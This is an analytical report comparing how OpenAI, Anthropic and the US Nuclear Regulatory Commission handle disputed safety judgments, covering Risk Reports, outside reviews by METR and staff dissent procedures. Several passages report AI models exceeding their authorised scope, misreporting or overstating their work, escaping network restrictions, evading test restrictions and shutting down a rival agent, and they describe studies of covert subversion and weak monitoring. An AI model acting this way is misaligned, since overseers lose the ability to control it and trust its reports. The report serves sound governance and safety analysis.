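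On September 1, twenty-five days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, making it the first the company had placed at that level. In one expert-led assessment, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped a browser's protected environment and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another, it gained higher privileges on a well-defended operating system, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Two successes do not amount to "many" systems, so the conclusion must also have rested on other tests and considerable judgment.

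Because of the Critical judgment, OpenAI restricted what most users could do with Astra, but it still released the model to the public. Altman had said in August that he wanted it to be generally available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it had promised for the launch, is dated September 3. The standard version of the model refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a demonstration attack for a newly found flaw. eWeek reports that a group of testers could use the model for more advanced work, and OpenAI planned to widen that access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive use.

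*Not For Private Gain* objects to this outcome, arguing that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have written into its policy beforehand. For each kind of Critical capability, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Under the framework, OpenAI was also expected to update the policy before any model got that far, but it reached the threshold without doing so.

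OpenAI could reply that it did specify safeguards in August and stopped the work that fell short of them. That reading of the rule is defensible, but it lets the company write the standard while it has a particular model that must meet it. A wider body could usefully have considered separately whether the August controls satisfied the halt rule. It would have needed the framework, the list of controls and someone who could judge whether the controls worked, but it would not have had to reopen the finding about Astra's capability.

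Under the framework, the SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the chief executive or a delegate decides what to do about it. News reports attributed the August judgment only to OpenAI, without naming the person or group that made it. There is no public account of a disagreement within the SAG, of its advice to Altman, or of any part the SSC played. The Astra case is therefore a good example of how to isolate a safety judgment and act on a provisional answer, but it reveals little about how OpenAI resolves a dispute.

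### GPT-6.1 Astra and the end of a release

Less than a month later, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work.

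Its tests had found several related problems. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a model that sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had or had not done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor but also less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between these qualities in a statement reported by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Persistence on difficult tasks may also make a model more likely to continue past a restriction.

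One bad result narrowed the first release and stopped the second, most likely because OpenAI could restrict access to Astra's dangerous skill. It trained the standard version to refuse certain requests and gave selected people more access. There is no comparable way to restrict a tendency to exceed instructions and misreport the work, which could appear in almost any long task. OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra without tools or independence, but there would have been little reason to, because it had designed the model to handle complicated work with little human help.

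The two judgments also relied on different standards. The Critical threshold has a published definition, though it needs interpretation. OpenAI has not published a comparable threshold for honesty or for staying in scope, so an outsider cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. The models released before and after it make the standard harder to infer. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and OpenAI released it. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the system card as quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

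These decisions may be consistent. A model that omits an obstacle from its report may be less worrying than one that ignores a restriction, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most of its alignment tests. But a reviewer asked whether GPT-6.1 "met the bar" would first have had to find out what that standard was. A comparative question would have been easier to answer, such as whether the new model misreported its actions more often than the last one on the same tasks.

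Jain explained the final decision, but none of the news reports identifies the person or body that made it. Appendix B gives such decisions to the chief executive or a delegate. The SAG may well have been involved, because a model with High or Critical capabilities must have a report on its safeguards against misalignment, and GPT-6.1 was the successor to a model at the Critical level. As one safeguard, such a report can include evidence that the model follows instructions and shows very little deception. Bad results on both would have weakened that part of the report's argument. It is unknown whether the SAG recommended against release or whether any of its members disagreed.

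OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

### Staged reviews since November 2026

OpenAI described a fuller process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026). A model now passes through three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test it in isolated environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, it becomes available to customers and the public. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, and it has introduced safety cases.

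More stages create more and earlier opportunities to refer a question. A dispute about whether a model respects its permissions could go to a wider body before employees give the model access to their files, when there is no launch date to meet. OpenAI has also made it easier to stop work in the meantime. When a model in training got past its network restrictions on September 20, the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported.

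The SAG's role in this process is less certain. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, but under Appendix B the SAG reviews the evidence for every deployment within the framework's scope. The new wording could reflect the larger number of decisions, since a group of senior leaders could hardly examine every small one about a research model. It could also make SAG review optional for decisions that used to require it. If so, much depends on who chooses which determinations the SAG sees. A team that is confident in its answer has little reason to refer it to the SAG, but it may be confident because it has overlooked something.

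Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) whose staff will work as "embedded assessors". Their first assessments cover models in training and internal use, and complement OpenAI's safety cases. Apollo's assignment comes close to proper terms of reference. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. They will test four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

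Each claim could be false while the others hold, so the set is more useful than a general question about whether the model is safe. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo has the right to investigate and publish, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

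Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was too narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Employees outside that list can also approach Apollo with a concern, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing it with them in substance.

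## Anthropic's Risk Reports and the outside review of one section

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a rule closer to referral than anything in OpenAI's framework. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate trust that elects members of the company's board, can ask for an outside review of a single section of a safety assessment. The rule is in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, seems to be the current one.

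Anthropic assesses the risks of its models in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In each report, it describes what the models can do, how they behave and what safeguards it has. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. A Risk Report covers every public model and the riskiest internal ones, so it is not tied to a particular release. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

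### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write a draft. The company then asks colleagues for internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually consults outsiders it trusts as well. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for implementing the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the LTBT with their decisions and the internal feedback.

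Unlike OpenAI's Appendix B, this gives an expert who objects at the feedback stage reason to expect that the objection will be sent with the report, first to the executives and later to the directors and trustees. The policy doesn't specify whether they receive the original comments or a summary. The directors and trustees also see the feedback only after the executives have decided.

Like Google, Anthropic can argue that a model adds little risk when competitors already offer the same capability, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the executives' approval is not enough, and both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

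Google's published framework has no such extra step. The step makes sense because a company's commercial interest is likely to bias its judgment of which risks are acceptable. Its weakness is that the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. If the executives decide, they could avoid the extra approval by concluding, perhaps sincerely, that the comparison was secondary.

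### What the LTBT can ask for

On April 29, in version 3.2 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave the LTBT the power to request reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, along with a right to regular briefings. If the LTBT asks, Anthropic will arrange a public or private outside review of a Risk Report "or sections thereof".

Anthropic must also arrange a full outside review, even if no one requests one, when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic decides whether a model meets this definition, so one contested safety judgment can determine whether a full outside review is required.

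People already disagree about that judgment. In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objected, citing a new METR estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in capability. The LTBT can request a review whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, so it doesn't have to settle this kind of argument first.

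Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the LTBT must approve them. Reviewers need experience in testing AI for dangerous abilities and tendencies, including knowledge of how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with it and similar companies. This requirement is weak, because a team that got most of its income from AI companies could still meet it.

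The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither can the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their organisation, and none of these people can have a relative, partner or housemate at Anthropic. These are minimum requirements, and they do not mention ties to Anthropic's competitors.

Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the LTBT, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. They address four matters:

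- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning is
- which of its key claims they disagree with, and why
- how Anthropic could reduce the risks further

The reviewers also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether any are relevant to their disagreements. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

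Reviewers with this brief can reach their own view of the risk, rather than only checking whether staff followed procedure. But the brief is the same for every section, whereas a referral would concern one disputed point. The LTBT could presumably add a specific question to a request, such as whether the biology team had given the model enough attempts at a task, though the policy does not mention this.

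The policy also doesn't put a release on hold while outside reviewers work, or require the executives to accept their conclusions. It gives the LTBT no power to delay a model, except in cases that depend on marginal risk, whereas OpenAI's SSC does have the power to delay a release. Anthropic would like outside reviews to finish before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and may eventually require this, but even then the executives would already have approved the report.

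The wording allows the LTBT to request a review of a Risk Report, but a disagreement about a new model may concern the separate analysis that Anthropic publishes at launch. The trustees could ask for a review of that analysis too, and Anthropic might well agree. If it did not, the trustees might have to wait months for the next Risk Report.

Neither Anthropic nor the LTBT appears to have announced a request under this rule. But METR has reviewed individual sections of Risk Reports, and its reviews give some idea of what such a request might produce.

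### The misalignment section

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered Claude Mythos 5, then the company's latest frontier model, and Model 2, an unreleased model used inside the company. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low", based on how the models behaved in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 gave misleading impressions of the quality of its work and tried to get around restrictions in its test environment. In one experiment, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

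The section on misalignment fills more than 60 pages. Anthropic defends the "low" rating with eight claims, which in plain language are roughly these:

1. The models probably do not have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about can be expected to do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model in all situations, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
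4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and that nobody has noticed, can be expected to do little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by known misalignment or by the kind that appears only in certain situations.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe caused by unnoticed misalignment that affects a model in all situations.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could come about.
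8. The risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The claims back each other up. For example, if a model is bad at acting covertly, staff would probably catch it even if they were wrong about its intentions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July, the month the report covered. But they thought it was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, which is roughly the first claim in the list, and they gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

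This disagreement about reasons matters more than the agreement about the rating, because good safeguards might still protect people when a company releases a stronger model, while limited capabilities only make the current models safe. If METR is right, Anthropic would have to show again that the risk was low each time its models improved significantly. Anthropic had partly conceded this. It acknowledged, among other limitations, that models might have stronger covert abilities than it believed, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thought.

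If a wider body had answered only whether the risk was low, it would have said yes and left out the most useful part of METR's review. A company that refers a question like this should also ask for the reasons and what would have to change for the answer to become no.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not change METR's overall conclusion, presumably because METR was not relying much on monitoring, but they could have changed the conclusion of a reviewer who was.

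### How the review came about

It is unclear who asked METR for this review. There is no public sign that the LTBT requested it, or that it began with a disagreement among Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several earlier METR reviews of the company's Risk Reports, so this one was probably part of an existing arrangement. If so, it resembles a routine second opinion more than a referral, although it exposed a real disagreement.

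Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the Risk Report. METR had worked from more material before. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it read drafts with and without redactions, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, received written answers and interviewed staff. When METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on a much larger investigation.

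| Published | What METR reviewed | What METR worked from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted draft, draft internal review, written answers, interviews |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers |
| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August Risk Report | Internal version of the Risk Report |
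| November 2026 | Automated research section of the same report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data |

The extra access in November may have affected the result. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by July 15. The October reviewers could criticise Anthropic's reasoning but could not search its records for evidence the company had overlooked or left out.

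METR did not have all the freedom that the *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives reviewers. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, METR made minor changes, mostly to wording and clarity, and kept its conclusions. A veto can make reviewers more cautious even if nobody uses it, though METR's criticism was blunt and included the phrase "far from adequate". The review came out on October 20, 67 days after the Risk Report. The policy's 30-day target runs from the day reviewers receive a report, and that date is not public, so it is unclear whether METR met the target.

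None of this necessarily breached the policy. Anthropic had not classified the models as highly capable, so the policy did not require a full outside review, and Anthropic may have regarded this one as voluntary. Still, the policy describes a stronger procedure than the one METR took part in.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that an agreement announced on October 15 ended Anthropic's veto over METR's findings. Anthropic can now require only narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic has divided the August report among reviewers with different expertise, as its policy allows. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons and still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

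The public may be unable to check a review's result even when the reviewers have better access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI had accelerated its research, and that the company then redacted the most important evidence from their November report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. That reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of data they cannot see, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

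### Whether the review changed anything

Anthropic does not appear to have held or altered any release because of the October review. It could not have done so for Mythos 5, which was already in use. The company had approved and published its Risk Report two months before METR published its comments.

There is no public evidence that the review influenced the next release. On November 9, less than three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. It again rated the risk from misalignment as low. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed and judged the new model moderately more capable than the last. If the low risk depended mainly on limited capability, even a moderate improvement was a reason to revisit METR's objections. Anthropic may have done this internally.

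The company also does not appear to have published a detailed reply to METR's finding on monitoring. It did respond to the November report on research acceleration, when McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Its closest response on monitoring was in documents it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, before a planned sale of shares. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company acknowledged its monitoring did not cover every deployment and might miss subtle misbehaviour. This fits METR's finding but did not respond to it directly. Companies list many possible problems in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

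Anthropic's management has delayed a general release over safety without a referral. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then it offered them only to a limited set of partners, to help with cyberdefence. Amodei believes Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its lead over competitors as a result. The company can therefore restrict a release for months while it works on one problem, but this decision concerned a different danger and came well before METR's review.

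Outside review has more visibly accompanied revisions to the reports. In March, METR published two reviews of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one of the version Anthropic released in February and one of a revised version. Its main disagreement was over the assessment of the model's alignment. In May, METR again published two reviews, both of the automated research section of the February Risk Report, because it expected Anthropic to update the text. A more accurate report is useful because the next group of executives may rely on it, but it is a smaller result than a change to a release, and METR's reviews came too late to do much more.

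### The internal review of 2025

Anthropic tried a different arrangement for its first report of this kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might take harmful actions on their own that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not completely negligible. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review, which Anthropic published on October 28, 2025, along with the report and METR's outside review.

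The whole report dealt with roughly the question that later became one section of the August Risk Report. Anthropic had therefore asked two sets of reviewers to assess a single safety judgment, without asking them to consider biological weapons or anything else about its models. It published the report and both reviews together, so readers could compare them before making up their minds about the report's conclusion.

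Internal and outside reviewers have different weaknesses. Ziegler and Hubinger worked at Anthropic, so they could more easily find out how it trained and monitored its models and could informally ask the authors about odd results. But they were reviewing their colleagues' work for their own employer. METR was more independent but relied on Anthropic for information. It also saw a draft of the internal review, so it could learn which parts of the argument had worried people who knew the systems well. Knowing this would help any outside panel with little time, but the October 2026 reviewers worked only from the Risk Report and had no separate internal review to consult.

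The current policy requires internal feedback on a Risk Report but does not require Anthropic to publish that feedback or name the people who gave it. Staff may speak more freely in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether the experts who drafted a section faced serious objections or how they answered them. The August report does include one unusual internal review, a short assessment of the misalignment section by Claude. This review might catch errors, but it is a poor substitute for colleagues who disagree, because Claude is also the subject of the section.

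Anthropic later used sabotage reports to avoid relying on a threshold that was difficult to assess. An earlier version of its policy required it to explain how it was managing misalignment risk once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 the company determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out and depended on more subjective judgments than it liked. It had already promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it wrote one for Opus 4.6 anyway. Murati had taken the same approach with GPT-4 Turbo.

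### Reporting a breach, and merely disagreeing

Employees who think Anthropic has broken its *Responsible Scaling Policy* can report it, anonymously or by name, to any of several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any substantiated breach, keep a record and protect the employee from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk.

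In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations, changes it described publicly in March. An informal inquiry suits someone who is unsure what a rule requires and does not want to accuse a colleague. The RSO has authority to interpret the policy and could quickly settle a question like the one about GPT-4 Turbo.

This system is less suited to disagreements about risk. Suppose the biosecurity specialist from the earlier example worked at Anthropic, and the biology team had run its tests, listened to the objection and reported its conclusion honestly. The policy requires Anthropic to investigate risks, explain its reasoning, and either keep its safeguards as described or report the changes. The team could be wrong about biology and still have complied, because the policy does not require every conclusion to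 be correct.

The specialist would have grounds for a complaint if the team had left out a result it knew was important, or if the company had dropped a safeguard described in a Risk Report without recording the change. Carelessness is a less clear case. Anthropic promises "direct, candid, and informative" reports and significant effort in looking for evidence of danger, so someone could argue that a sufficiently careless analysis breaks that promise. But then the specialist would have to accuse colleagues of carelessness just to get another opinion on their tests, and an investigator could reject the accusation without deciding who was right about the model.

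Anthropic also commissions an outside check of its compliance about once a year, but the policy limits that check to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes". The specialist would probably do better to put the objection in the internal feedback on the next Risk Report and hope that a trustee reads it and asks for a review of that section. The policy gives employees no formal way to request such a review themselves.

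## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for staff dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants, gives its staff a formal way to make the agency review a safety judgment simply because they think it is wrong, without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer its staff an equivalent. The NRC's procedure, called the Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) programme, dates from about 1976. According to an NRC history of the agency's safety culture, it apparently began because some technical staff had been raising their concerns in public.

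### Before and after the signature

The NRC has two procedures for formal dissent, and which one applies depends on whether a manager has signed the disputed document. Before the signature, staff use non-concurrence. The NRC's 2020 directive on this procedure covers documents still circulating among the people who have to agree to them. Someone who helped write or review the draft can decline to concur and explain why in writing. After the signature, the agency has an established position, and anyone who disagrees with it must file a differing professional opinion (DPO), according to the NRC's summary of the two procedures. An employee whose non-concurrence fails can still file a DPO once the document is issued.

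At the hypothetical AI company, the biosecurity specialist would file a non-concurrence while the biology team's conclusion was still a draft, and a DPO once the company had adopted it.

Neither procedure guarantees that a disputed document or position will be put on hold. According to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a manager with a "compelling reason" could sign a document before anyone had finished evaluating the non-concurrence. Harrison, who led an internal review of the two procedures, recommended that the manager first coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs both procedures. A differing professional opinion does not suspend the position it challenges, but if one seems to reveal an immediate danger to the public, senior managers or the commissioners can act on it "as appropriate".

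### From filing to decision

The best public guide to the steps of the DPO procedure is a management directive that the NRC (2023) approved in July 2023, although the agency has since shortened the time targets.

Any employee or contractor may file, including managers. The main exceptions are the commissioners themselves and people with limited appointments to confidential or policy-making posts. Filers should normally try to settle the matter informally first, but they do not need a supervisor's permission to file. They can prepare the filing during working hours, but must agree with their supervisor on how many hours to use.

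The filer uses a standard form to identify the NRC's position and the document that contains it, explain how their own view differs, describe what could happen if the NRC does not adopt their view, and propose alternatives. They rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. They also list the expertise a reviewer would need and can name possible panel members in order of preference. Someone who wants to stay unknown can ask a manager to file for them, but the programme does not cover fully anonymous filings.

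The Differing Views Program Manager screens the filing with the director of the Office of Enforcement. They can reject it if the agency has not yet taken a position, if it is a personnel grievance or a misconduct allegation, or if the programme has already dealt with the issue and there is no significant new information. The directive allows other grounds for rejection, but it does not list a weak argument as one. If they reject the filing, the filer receives the reasons and suggestions for other routes. The programme manager can also bring the filer and the decision-maker together to look for a quick solution. If that fails, the DPO continues.

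The panel normally has three members, including one from the filer's list if the filer supplied a list. The chair is a senior executive or senior-level adviser, usually from a different office. No member should have authority over the filer, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position.

The panel then meets the filer and writes a short summary of the issues, which it sends to the filer for agreement. This summary works much like terms of reference. The panel has to stay within it and can add an issue only if both the decision-maker and the director of the Office of Enforcement approve. It can report any other problems it notices in a separate memo. It should not consider the filer's qualifications or motives.

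The panel only advises. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision. This is the procedure's weakest point, because three independent people examine the dispute but someone with a stake in the original position decides it. The decision-maker must give the filer a written decision, with reasons that an independent reader could follow.

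An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. Contractors cannot appeal. The appeal must stay within the original issues and does not require a new panel. The decision on the appeal is final, and filers must carry out any work that follows from it, even if they still disagree.

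| Step | Target in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 business days |
| Attempt at a quick solution | 10 business days |
| Forming the panel | 10 business days |
| Panel's review and report | 75 business days |
| Decision | 30 business days |
| **Whole DPO** | **135 business days** |
| Time allowed to file an appeal | 15 business days |
| Appeal | 77 business days |

A DPO that went all the way through could therefore take more than ten months without missing a target.

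When the case closes, the programme manager assembles a file with the original filing, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal. The filer can ask management to consider publishing it, and the decision-maker decides which parts to release. The programme manager posts closed cases on an internal website so other employees can learn the outcome. If the NRC keeps a file internal, it may still have to release it later under the Freedom of Information Act.

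### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

The best-known DPO concerned earthquake risk at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant that Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) operates on the Californian coast. Michael Peck, who filed it, had been the NRC's senior resident inspector there. In 2011, three years after the Shoreline fault was discovered nearby, PG&E sent the NRC a new evaluation of the local geology. It concluded that three local faults could shake the ground significantly harder than the plant's "safe shutdown earthquake", the earthquake that its design basis requires it to survive well enough to shut down safely. In *Differing Professional Opinion* (2013), Peck objected that the NRC's response to the evaluation was inconsistent with its own requirements and with the plant's operating licence.

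The question was thus whether the new data put the plant outside its design basis, which would mean PG&E needed a licence amendment. Peck had found no immediate or significant safety issue, according to a summary in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, but he warned that running a plant outside its design basis erodes the margin of safety. He still argued that the plant should close during the amendment process, New Times, a local newspaper, reported.

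The programme manager received the DPO on July 19, 2013, and accepted it on July 31, according to Pedersen's memo *Differing Professional Opinion Involving Diablo Canyon Seismic Issues*. The panel ruled against Peck, which left in place the NRC's view that Diablo Canyon was properly licensed to withstand the strongest shaking the Shoreline fault could produce. Peck appealed and lost. According to New Times' *Solid Ground*, the NRC released its response on September 10, 2014, within an hour of another announcement about the plant's earthquake safety. That was nearly 14 months after the filing, and the plant kept running throughout and afterwards.

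The Associated Press had already made the dispute public by reporting on the filing in August. On the day of the release, Friends of the Earth accused the agency in *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014) of suppressing Peck's report for more than a year. The environmental group described the report as a warning that the plant might not be safe in an earthquake stronger than it was designed for, which is a broader issue than the licensing question Peck had raised.

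The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* stayed closer to the issues in Peck's filing. The advocacy group, which had obtained internal NRC emails and memos, argued that Peck was right. It wrote that PG&E had not fully evaluated whether shaking from the Shoreline fault could damage vital components, and that some of its other evaluations used methods the NRC did not accept. A plant might be strong enough to survive an earthquake even if its operator has not shown this in the way the licence requires, so reassurance about its strength would not have answered Peck. An agreed summary of the issues helps to prevent this kind of mismatch between objection and reply.

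Peck obliged the agency to produce a reasoned answer that its critics could read and attack, though he did not change its position. On the morning of the release, NRC staff wrote in an email that it was very important to make the executive director's decision public, because they expected a lot of interest in Diablo Canyon that day. It is hard to know whether they would have hurried if the press had not already found the story.

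### Caseload, delay and trust

Few people use the programme. The NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004, or two to three a year. One filer had withdrawn, and the agency had issued 24 decisions. In 2026 Mike King, the executive director for operations, put the combined total of DPOs and non-concurrences at about ten a year or fewer, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The open right to file has therefore produced few disputes relative to the thousands of decisions the NRC makes each year.

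A low number of filings could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, or that they are afraid to file. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons and does not measure how well the procedures work. It would be more useful to know which filings made a positive difference and how many hours staff spent on each. Harrison recommended that the agency track both, which suggests that it was not systematically tracking either in 2018.

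The same interviewees thought the NRC would keep both procedures even if neither ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to express a view and get a response. They disagreed about the procedures' faults. In the more than 400 complaints Harrison compiled, filers mostly doubted whether the procedures were effective, while the managers who decided the cases mostly objected to the work involved. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not be used to test the others.

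Surveys conflict on how much NRC staff trust the agency's dissent procedures. In a survey by the agency's inspector general, staff rated their ability to raise different professional opinions lower than in earlier years (NRC post reproduced in Kearney, 2012). Two years later, the NRC reported that most staff would be willing to use the Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) process. But *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites surveys in which only 15 percent were willing to raise a safety concern through that process, and 53 percent thought their colleagues would not use non-concurrence. The gap is so large that the surveys probably asked different questions. For example, an employee might be willing to file a DPO as a last resort but name other routes they would try first.

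The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* cites 2015 survey figures from an internal 2018 study. Only 68 percent of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and one in five had heard of somebody who had met with a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. Utility Dive reports that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of DPO users felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. Few DPOs are filed each year, so this was probably a handful of people, and those who had lost their cases may have been especially unhappy. Even so, a colleague deciding whether to file would ask these people about their experience.

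### A much faster procedure in 2026

The programme still exists, but the NRC has tried to make it much quicker. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear licensing, directed the agency to keep a differing opinion's effect on schedules proportionate to the issue's safety significance. Harrison had recommended something similar, and in October 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* urged the agency to continue in that direction.

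On March 6, 2026, the NRC cut its target time for a DPO from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Non-concurrences, which had taken 59 business days, now have a target of 11 to 15. Staff use a new screening tool to rank each case by safety significance, and they check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. Reviewers now work only on the case until they finish it, instead of fitting it around their normal duties. King told Nuclear News that reviews would be just as thorough, and that many past disputes had been slow even though they were "not all that safety significant".

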